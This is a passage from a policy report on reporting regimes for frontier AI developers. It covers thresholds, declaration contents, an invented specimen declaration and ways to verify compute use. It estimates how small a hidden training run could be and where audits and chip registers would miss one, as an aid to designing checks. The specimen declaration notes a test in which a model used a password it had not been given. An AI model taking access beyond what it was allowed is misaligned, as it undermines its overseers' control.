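Take the model from the earlier worked example, which uses 400 billion parameters for each token. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 operations per parameter per token:

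2 × (4 × 10^11) × 1,000 = 8 × 10^14 FLOP

If the model instead makes 100 separate attempts at the same question and reasons for 100,000 tokens in each, it uses 8 × 10^18 FLOP, 10,000 times as much. The answer to a hard problem may be far better. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, because training ended before anyone asked the question.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned before answering and did better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one big model.

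Adding run-time compute to the training total would not fix the problem. If people asked the model in the example a billion questions a day, with answers of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass 10^26 in about four months. The threshold would then select popular models instead of capable ones. A developer that publishes its model's weights couldn't calculate the total, since other people run copies on their own machines. And if future models keep learning while in use, training them and running them will become hard to distinguish.

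It makes more sense to test models with generous run-time compute and to count a company's research compute as part of its spending. A spending trigger covers chips used for experiments, reinforcement learning or long reasoning without requiring anyone to distinguish between these uses.

### A combined rule

| Trigger | Known before training | Outsiders can check it | Hard to game | Covers few companies |
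|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Yes, from computing records | Fairly, but efficient developers avoid it legally | At first, then more each year |
| Capabilities index | No | Yes, for released models | Fairly, if testers control the settings | Yes, if measured against the best |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with a common test and access to the raw model | No | Depends on the line |
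| Revenue | Yes | Yes, where companies publish accounts | Fairly | Yes, but misses labs that sell nothing |
| Research spending | Yes | Partly, with common accounting rules | Yes, for companies far above the line | Yes |

Research spending looks like the best main trigger, with training compute and test scores covering its gaps. A developer would join the regime if it met any one of these conditions:

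- It spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past 12 months, or plans to in the next 12. Free or discounted computing counts at the market price.
- It has trained, or plans to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- It has released a model that scores within an agreed distance of the best on a shared index.

A developer in the regime would report every model above 10^25 FLOP and its most capable model, whatever that model's training compute. The lower threshold would therefore apply only to companies already in the regime, and small companies with ordinary models would be exempt.

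Three invented developers show how this differs from simpler rules. Each is deliberately awkward.

| | Rich laboratory | Start-up | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly research spending | $8 billion, with $700 million on models above 10^25 FLOP | $200 million | $200 million, plus free use of 50,000 chips |
| Yearly revenue | $15 billion | $5 million | None |
| Largest training run | 8 × 10^24 FLOP this year; 3 × 10^25 earlier | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
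| Training compute above 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| SB 27's trigger | Missed | Missed | Missed, if only cash counts |
| Combined rule | Covered by spending | Covered by its training run | Covered by spending |

SB 27's supporters worry about the rich laboratory, which has moved most of its work to efficient models, so its newest model falls below even the EU's threshold. The combined rule covers the laboratory because of its total spending and requires it to report that model because it is the company's best. The company could name a weaker model instead. Outside testers would soon notice if the company sold both models, but a false answer about internal models would be much harder to catch.

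The start-up has put most of its money into one giant run, which would bring it under the regime. If the run had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the start-up would have no reporting duties unless its released model was among the best. That seems about right for a company with a few dozen staff and one model.

The state-backed laboratory looks small in its accounts because the government provides its chips. At an assumed market price of $2 per chip-hour, a year's use is worth:

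50,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $876 million

Adding the $200 million in cash brings its spending to almost $1.08 billion. Without the valuation rule, a government could keep a national laboratory out of the regime by paying the laboratory's bills directly, and a rival government would have good reason to refuse to join.

The combined rule would cover some companies that spend heavily but have achieved little. Their reports would be uninteresting but easy to write. Judging by Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, a reasonable guess is that the rule would cover ten to twenty companies worldwide at first. Governments would need to raise the $1 billion threshold as research budgets grow, but if they raised it too quickly, the rule would stop covering efficient companies that spend less than their rivals.

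A small laboratory could still avoid reporting if it trained a strong model cheaply and kept it private, because it would have no large budget, no giant training run and no public model to test. This gap is tolerable while staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year, since such a laboratory would struggle to keep up for long. It would become serious if a stolen training method, or AI that does most of the research itself, let a small group catch up for a few million dollars.

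## What is reported, when and to whom

The combined rule determines which companies must report, but not what their reports must contain. A government will want detailed reports from its own companies, but will want rival governments to see as little of those reports as possible. It can have both if each report has two versions, a full one for the home authority and a short one for other states.

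### What a report could contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details too sensitive to publish. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) works out what this could mean for a company about to start a large training run, weighing the benefit of sharing each kind of information against the harm. The table draws on that paper, adds internal use and training methods, and is ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

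| Information | What a government could do with it | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| That a run is planned | Find a contact and line up testers | That the developer is still competing, which is rarely news |
| Dates and compute | Schedule tests, see which duties apply | Likely release date, cost of the run, size of the cluster |
| Site | Help protect it, ask about runs nobody has reported | Where to spy or sabotage |
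| Security measures | Spot weak defences and offer help | Which defences to get around |
| Test results | Warn the agencies that deal with hacking or biological attacks | How strong the model is, and whether it is worth stealing |
| Internal use | Judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research | How far ahead the company may soon be |
| Training methods | Very little, without staff who could build such a model themselves | How to build the model |

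Belfield points out that companies already have the information the paper lists, because nobody starts such an expensive training run without planning it. Secrecy is therefore a much more serious objection to reporting than paperwork.

Harmless-looking lines can give away a lot in combination. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, reports a run of 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP that lasts 64 days, or 5.53 million seconds. A rival that assumes H100 chips working at 40% of peak speed can work out how many Larkfield used:

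(6.8 × 10^25) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 5.53 × 10^6) ≈ 31,000 chips

At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $95 million. If the rival also sees the test scores, it can tell how efficient Larkfield's training methods are, which is probably more useful to it than knowing the cost. Outsiders do use such small pieces of information, as Nesov did after Anthropic's brief disclosure in December.

Other states could instead see the quarter in which training ends and a range for the compute used, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of only 2.2 on average, so a range whose top is about three times its bottom wouldn't tell a rival much more than it could estimate for itself.

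The home authority should get exact figures, partly so that it can check them against each other. Belfield notes that the length of a run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should be roughly consistent. If a company forecasts a weak model from a very large run, the authority has reason to ask questions. This check is less reliable now that some developers get much more capability from the same compute, but it takes little effort.

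Belfield doubts that companies can keep their largest sites secret for long, since satellites can detect gas turbines and power lines. That seems right, but a rival who found a site wouldn't necessarily know which training run was happening there or when. Other states should therefore learn only which country the run is in.

Belfield suggests that a company publicly state whether it meets its security commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, it has reached. Rival states shouldn't see even the level, because their spies could use it to target the least secure companies first.

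The form should exclude training methods. Leaking them would do more damage than leaking anything else on the list, and the authority has no routine use for them. It could still ask about them after an accident.

### The American draft rule

The most detailed official description of such a report is in a draft rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The rule would have put the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on a regular schedule.

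Every quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Buying or building a very large computing cluster would also have required a report. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

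The questions had to cover training plans, model weights and red-team results, as the order did. They also had to cover how the company protected its training from sophisticated attackers, what it had done about the red-team results, and anything else relevant to the model's safety or to national security.

The draft's split between a short notice and a longer set of questions is worth copying, because a government can share the notice without sharing the answers. After reporting a run, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. This requirement is also sensible, because it would let an authority distinguish a company that had stopped large training runs from one that had failed to file.

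The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is oddly wide, given that the department had sent a compulsory survey to the likely companies in January 2024. Perhaps it didn't want to reveal their answers. The bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's time per quarter. Even if only five companies had to report, the cost would be trivial next to that of a training run.

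Other governments would find the draft's stated purpose harder to accept. The Bureau of Industry and Security told the public that the information would help make AI safe, reliable and resistant to attack. The legal text puts much more weight on weapons and military competitiveness, and says the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate development of these models. This emphasis was probably unavoidable, because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act. But a reporting system meant to help equip the American armed forces would hardly reassure China. A shared regime would need its own law, with a purpose that both sides could state in the same words.

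The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, so nobody filed a quarterly report under the rule.

### When a report is due

A report before training gives the government the most time, but its figures are forecasts, and some planned runs never happen. A quarterly schedule can also miss the start of a run that a company decides on quickly. Under the American draft, a company that decided on 16 April to start a 100-day run immediately would first have reported it on 15 July, ten days before training ended. Its answers to the bureau's questions might have arrived in mid-August. It would be better to tie the notice to the decision, for example by requiring it 30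 days before a run starts, or on the day the company approves the run if that is later.

A report when the model crosses the threshold relies less on forecasts. It gives more warning the further the run goes past the threshold. Larkfield performs about 10^24 operations a day, so it crosses 10^25 on day ten of 64. Even if the report took the two weeks that European law allows, the authority would receive it about 40 days before training ended. If training on the same cluster stopped at 1.1 × 10^25, it would end on day eleven, and the report could arrive after the model was complete. This kind of report is most useful as a backstop for models that cross the threshold unexpectedly, such as an old model that gets a long new round of reinforcement learning.

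A report before release suits dangers that begin when the public gets access, such as criminals using a model to write malicious software. But while a company keeps a model to itself, thieves can steal the weights, the model can do damage on the company's own systems, and staff can use it to build its successor. A report before release comes too late for these dangers, and a company that never releases the model never has to report it.

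This delay matters, for example, for Anthropic's internal models, the latest of which outscores its best public one. METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at models the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public could not read that judgement until 5 November, almost four months later.

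A government should therefore be notified before internal use of a model begins. That moment is hard to pinpoint because engineers try out unfinished copies throughout training. A workable rule would be that internal use begins when staff or other AI systems first use the model for any work except training and testing it. Two weeks' notice would be enough for a government to ask questions or offer testers. A company could give notice while training was still under way, so it wouldn't have to leave a finished model idle.

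Incident reports contain facts instead of forecasts, and they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put on a form. Current laws give companies between 24 hours and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the jurisdiction and the danger. Incident reports should cover every model that a company in the regime operates, because a small model can also cause a serious accident.

### Who should receive it

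Belfield considers reporting only to the public and to trusted actors such as home governments. A regime among rivals also has to specify what information the other side receives.

The full report should go to a national authority, which can order a company to answer and punish it for lying. Companies will want strong legal secrecy in return. Under the American draft, the government could not have disclosed the answers unless the President decided that keeping them secret was contrary to the national defense. Read literally, that would also have stopped officials from giving Beijing a one-line summary. A law for a shared regime would have to list the information the authority may pass on and protect everything else.

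Some of this information is more useful to an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, than to the authority. Belfield notes that such institutes can reserve staff and time if they know when training will end. They need the dates, the expected abilities and access to the model, but not the address of the data centre. Sharing sensitive details with fewer bodies also reduces the number of places they could be stolen from.

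An international secretariat could keep the forms uniform, follow up on late filings and publish totals. Its staff would presumably come from the member states, so each government should assume that its rivals can read whatever the secretariat holds. The secretariat should therefore get the same short version as other states.

Sending reports directly to other states raises a competition law problem that Belfield mentions only for companies. The law shouldn't be an obstacle when a company publishes sensitive information or gives it to a government, but it could be when a few competitors exchange it privately. A government that funds its own national laboratory is close to being a competitor, which is another reason to give other states bands and dates rounded to the quarter.

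The case for making reports public is stronger than governments might like. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that outsiders could check. Some parts of a report could be published with little downside. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to object to disclosing which groups will test a model and for how many weeks, since they often publish similar details after training. If these details were public, a company that gave its testers only three days would have to explain why.

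### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

In September 2026, Anthropic published three kinds of internal measurements that no law required it to disclose. It says they cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its compute among activities. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

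A declaration would be more useful if it also showed how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing by type of work and publish the split. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of compute at a company working at full speed and 20% at one that has agreed to slow down. Such percentages would reveal a change of direction without describing any single run. Publishing them carries some risk, because a rival that knows a company's total spending can calculate how much it spends on each type of work.

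Anthropic is much more guarded about the figures behind its measurements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. The company instead lets outside evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. It began by giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

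The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR says it saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. It also interviewed staff. The work took about 11 weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the speedup came from AI's own contribution.

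Readers could see that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This motive is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

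Redactions may matter more when a company's public summary is misleading. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to Chan and Huamani, concluded that the public one understated how much AI was accelerating research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions side by side. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording wasn't false, but it would have given a government that relied on it too reassuring a picture.

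METR was also confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. A compute-only declaration would have omitted the most important change at the company that year. Reporting test scores and internal use would have revealed more, but that information is much closer to what Anthropic was protecting.

The home authority can't count on the public version, so it needs the private one. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary. A routine filing would be less dramatic than a subpoena and would reach people with the time to read it. Other states will have to accept gaps, but the authority should mark each one as withheld, much as METR did, so that nobody assumes there was nothing to report.

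Companies may reveal more when a competitor goes first. OpenAI published its pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December, calling this "responding in kind". An exchange of short declarations between governments would use the same incentive, though reciprocity is easier between two American companies that know each other well.

### A specimen declaration

Larkfield AI sent a one-line notice in January 2027. It files this fuller declaration on 17 May, after finishing training and two weeks before its staff start using the model. The training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the American thresholds would not cover it. Larkfield has to report because it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model.

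| Line | What the home authority sees | What other states see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI | Same |
| Reason for reporting | Research spending of $2.3 billion in the past 12 months; model above 10^25 FLOP | "Spending and compute" |
| Contact | Head of security, with a number staffed day and night | The authority's own emergency number |
| Model | L-4, new pretraining run, Larkfield's most capable model | "New model, developer's best" |
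| Training dates | 1 March to 3 May 2027 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Training compute | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP from parameters and data; 6.6 × 10^25 from chip records | 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute by stage | Pretraining 5.4 × 10^25; reinforcement learning and synthetic data 1.4 × 10^25 | Withheld |
| Site | Full address; 30,000 H100 chips rented from a named cloud company | Country only |
| Security | RAND level 3; latest outside review in February; two weaknesses still open | "Security statement received" |
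| General ability | 3 points below the best released model on the shared index | "Within 10 points of the best" |
| Dangerous abilities | Completed 4 of 10 simulated network attacks; biology trial due in July | Areas tested; results withheld |
| Outside testers | Two named groups, six weeks each | Same, and public |
| Internal use | From 31 May; 1,800 staff; writing code and designing AI experiments | "Begins second quarter of 2027; includes AI research" |
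| Division of compute, past quarter | Research 58%, customers 37%, safety 5% | Withheld; yearly average for all companies published |
| Planned release | None | Withheld |
| Incidents so far | One: during a test, the model used a password it had not been given; contained the same day | "One, contained" |
| Training methods | Not requested | Not requested |
| Signed | Chief executive, who is liable for false statements | Confirmation of signature |

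## Checking that reports are true and complete

Larkfield's chief executive is liable for false statements, but this liability matters only if somebody can detect them. An authority has to check whether the figures in a report are right and whether the company has left out a training run. Finding a missing run is much harder than checking figures, and it matters more between rival governments.

If a developer reports a wrong figure, the authority at least knows which records to check. Larkfield says it rented 30,000 H100 chips for 64 days, so the cloud company should have billed it for about 46 million chip-hours. At their 16-bit peak speed, those chips could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Larkfield's figure of 6.6 × 10^25 implies that they ran at 40% of peak, which is normal. If it had declared 2 × 10^25 with the same bill, that would imply only 12% of peak, and the authority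 would have good reason to ask why.

An undeclared run gives the authority no figure to check, so somebody has to account for all the chips that could have done the work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this into confirming that known data centres aren't doing unreported work and confirming that there are no unknown data centres big enough to matter. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so a regime is about as effective as its weakest check.

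If a government understates the compute of a declared model, its rival can still ask about that model, but the rival won't know to ask about a model that was never reported. The home authority, which would normally punish the company for the omission, may also have agreed to it.

### How small a hidden run could be

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes:

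10^25 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A run of 10^26 takes ten times as many. A developer can use more chips for less time or fewer for longer.

| Length of run | Chips needed for 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| One year | 800 | 8,000 |

Two American data centres indicate how much electricity a training run needs. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates that Meta's site has the computing power of 151,000 H100s and that its computers draw 133 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site has the power of 199,000 H100s and draws 237 megawatts. That is 0.9 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At about 1 kilowatt each, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29 megawatts, or roughly a fifth of what Eagle Mountain's computers draw. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3 megawatts over the same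 period, though Eagle Mountain could finish it in two days using all its computers.

As training methods improve, the hidden run would need even fewer chips. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 4,900 in a year and 810 in two. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would take 15,000 in a year and 8,100 in two.

backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. That seems right for an agreement meant to stop a capability from spreading. But Baker and colleagues had already conceded in 2025 that no agreement could do this indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the frontier, so that governments understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become cheap. A reporting regime has the same modest aim.

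The calculation also makes hiding look easier than it is. An efficient run depends on methods that usually take many experiments to discover. A secret laboratory trying to stay at the frontier would therefore need far more chips than its final run used, which would make it easier to find than the run alone.

### What each kind of check can do

The means of checking run roughly from the least intrusive to the most, although satellites need nobody's permission.

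| Means | What it can establish | What it reveals | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and auditors | Whether declared figures match the logs | Detailed logs, to the auditor | Records do; full compute audits are a proposal |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Whether a report omits important models or risks | Trade secrets, to a few outsiders | Yes, by invitation |
| Whistleblowers | False figures and hidden runs | Whatever the employee discloses | Partly, with limited legal protection |
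| Cloud companies' reports | How many chip-hours a customer rented | The size and timing of the customer's work | Billing records do; no general duty to report them |
| Chip sales records | Who could own enough chips | A country's stock of computing power | Sales records do; a shared register doesn't |
| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Little that outsiders can't already see | Yes |
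| Inspections | Whether buildings and chips match a declaration | Site layout and security | Not between rivals for AI |
| Mechanisms in or beside chips | How much the chips computed, and perhaps for what | Potentially a great deal, if badly designed | Some parts do, but they aren't secure enough |

### Company records and auditors

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they split their compute, and they have the most detailed proposal for auditing those reports. Each job's log would record the hours used, the type of chip and, for research jobs, the owner, code and data. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs, and the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. The company would publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The published report would describe a random sample of the projects that the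 company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, and would list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

Dean and Larsen designed this scheme to show whether a company had really slowed down. They think the basic version would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is best read as a target.

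Even a 6% error would be too large for finding a single run. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter would have rented more than twice that many. If the audit missed 6% of the compute for 100 days, the missing work could amount to:

60,000 × 100 × (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough for two runs of 10^26 or twenty of 10^25. An audit could show that a company had cut its research by half and still miss the model a rival most wanted to know about.

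Auditors could do better by sampling chips' records instead of relying on totals. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 0.3% of this company's chips, so a random sample of 1,000 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one used in the run. This works only if the company can't rewrite the records and the auditor can recognise the job, but it takes much less effort than reviewing every chip's records.

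California's SB 53 divides the work in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. In November 2026, Carnegie recommended that the state strengthen its system for evaluating AI, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. These recommendations are sensible, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much compute they use, so California has no compute figure to audit.

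California has begun to build the profession of auditors it would need, through the September laws described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One obvious pitfall is that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient auditor. In a reporting regime, the authority should assign the auditor and the company should pay.

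### People on the inside

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can notice an unreported model without adding up any compute, because they can see which models the staff use and ask where those models came from. Anthropic plans to extend the kind of access it gave METR to several organisations, which would also check safety practices and report incidents.

However, the access is voluntary, and a company that wanted to hide a model wouldn't introduce the evaluators to the team building it. Good access doesn't always settle the question either, since METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. The United States and China also seem unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their leading laboratories, so each would have to trust people the other had approved.

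Employees are more likely than evaluators to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues note that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. If 200 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%, so smaller teams and more automated research would weaken this check. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and a government can choose loyal ones.

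Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims, because employees can't know that a declaration is false if they have never seen it. They also suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular in-person meetings. Larkfield's engineers might see the lines on compute and internal use but not those on security weaknesses.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the law's safeguards. The problem is much worse between rival governments, because either could treat an employee who contacts the other side as a spy. A shared regime would need an agreed channel limited to the contents of declarations, but few employees of a state laboratory would dare to use it.

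### Cloud companies and chip sellers

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief that gives independent scientists' views, warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks. For verification, it lists human-led audits, hard-to-falsify software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. The Board also considers it technically feasible for developers to notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and for cloud companies to verify the notice before supplying the chips.

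A cloud company that must refuse unregistered customers is enforcing something close to a licence, which makes the duty politically difficult. The Board notes that its model could support licensing. In a pure reporting regime, the cloud company should supply chips to unregistered customers too and report each customer's total compute use to the authority. On the assumptions above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. The company could alert the authority when a customer reached half of that, without looking at anybody's data or code.

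*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey that rates 20 hardware mechanisms, classes this use of billing records as ready to deploy. But the records are incomplete, because a customer can divide its work among several providers or rent in a country outside the regime, and a company that owns its chips receives no bill. Software that recognises AI training from patterns in power and network use has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

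Chip sales records also cover companies that own their computers. They are fairly promising because one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, but chips already in use would be hard to trace.

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024. A register that correctly located 99% of them would miss 15,000 to 20,000, which is enough for at least five 100-day runs of 10^25 FLOP but too few for one of 10^26 in the same time. Sales records can show that a country has too few unaccounted-for chips for a large secret programme, but they can't rule out a single efficient model.

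### Satellites and electricity

Private researchers already make good estimates of large data centres' capacity by combining satellite images with permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a large data centre's cooling equipment is hard to hide, and that its size helps to show the site's capacity. At Eagle Mountain, coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that the fans were turning, and cars were parked at the doors.

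Satellite images can also be used to correct official accounts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied Khazna's site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that company announcements didn't match activity on the ground. A government could use the same methods on its rival without asking the rival for anything.

Satellites are most useful for checking whether a country's declared sites add up to roughly the computing power it appears to have. Their images can't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site, but marks even that as speculative. Electricity readings have a similar limit, since climate simulations can also draw high power for weeks. The hardware survey found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. A hidden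 site drawing 3 megawatts could also pass for an ordinary data centre.

### Inspectors and chips

Inspectors could count chips and confirm that a site matches its declaration, but they would need special tools to tell what its computers are working on.

One way to check a report is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model as it learns, and the inspector chooses a random stretch between two copies. A trusted computer then runs that stretch again and checks whether it produces roughly the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake records that pass this check, so the method needs further tests. It also cannot detect training runs that the developer never reported.

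The trusted computer would have to handle the developer's code and data. Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides secure, where the developer's side ensures that little more than a verdict leaves the building. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques with a similar aim, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and proves that the result is genuine. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent analyses found one such technique, the zero-knowledge proof, promising but impractical for the largest models.

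Meters in the chips could in principle count every operation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. The hardware survey estimates that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and early 2035. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed even more widely about hardware that would work between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it could never work.

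Devices attached to existing chips might be ready sooner. They could measure power or sample the data passing between chips, then compare the readings with the declared work. Precise checks might take one device per chip, so millions in total, and both sides would have to make sure that none contained spying equipment. The survey's central finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. It recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

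### Reporting needs less checking than limits

Under a limit on training, one hidden run can be very valuable because everyone else has stopped. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI research requires companies to account for all their compute, since they could otherwise move the forbidden work to unmonitored chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking what they do aren't ready.

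A reporting regime leaves everyone free to train, so a company that hides a run gains some secrecy, and its rivals lose information they wouldn't have had without the regime. The main harm is false confidence, which governments can reduce by treating the reports as incomplete. Governments can therefore tolerate missed runs, which they couldn't do under a cap, and can start the regime without waiting for new chips.

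The regime still needs enough checking to make regular omissions risky. A government that suspects its rival of reporting only second-best models will soon do the same. A reasonable starting package would be a yearly audit of each covered company's total compute, chip-hour totals from cloud companies, and a protected channel for employees. The home authority would see the details and tell other states whether the auditor had found unexplained gaps. Each state would also compare other states' declared sites with its own satellite images and intelligence.

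This package would be fairly good at catching an ordinary company that lied to its own government. It would be much weaker against a government that helped to hide a model, particularly one trained with 10^25 FLOP. No check available today solves that problem, and governments shouldn't claim otherwise when they sign.

Doubtful cases should lead to questions before accusations. Baker and colleagues list responses that escalate from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation, to temporary shutdowns and penalties. A reporting regime could stop at the investigation and let a dissatisfied state withhold its own reports in return. Shutdowns, and chips that lock themselves when their owner breaks a rule, belong in agreements that limit training. Few governments would install devices for checking reports if those devices could also switch off their country's data centres.

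## How older agreements set declaration thresholds

For decades, governments have asked each other for declarations about dangerous technology, often only above a set quantity. Four of these arrangements, covering chemicals, nuclear material, fast computers and biological research, are useful comparisons for a compute threshold. Governments accepted each for a different reason.

### Chemicals: one quantity to declare, a larger one to inspect

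The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules, which roughly reflect a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to warfare (UK government guidance, 2016). Schedule 1 covers agents with almost no peaceful use, and inspectors can visit every facility that declares them. For Schedule 2, the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets one yearly quantity above which a plant must be declared and another above which it can be inspected. Schedule 3 also has separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, and *Thresholds*, a guide by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, lists the one for inspection.

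| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Weapon ingredients in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A small plant only has to send in a form, while a large one also has to let inspectors in. The thresholds for declaration and inspection are both lower for more dangerous chemicals. The 2023 US executive order on AI similarly set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

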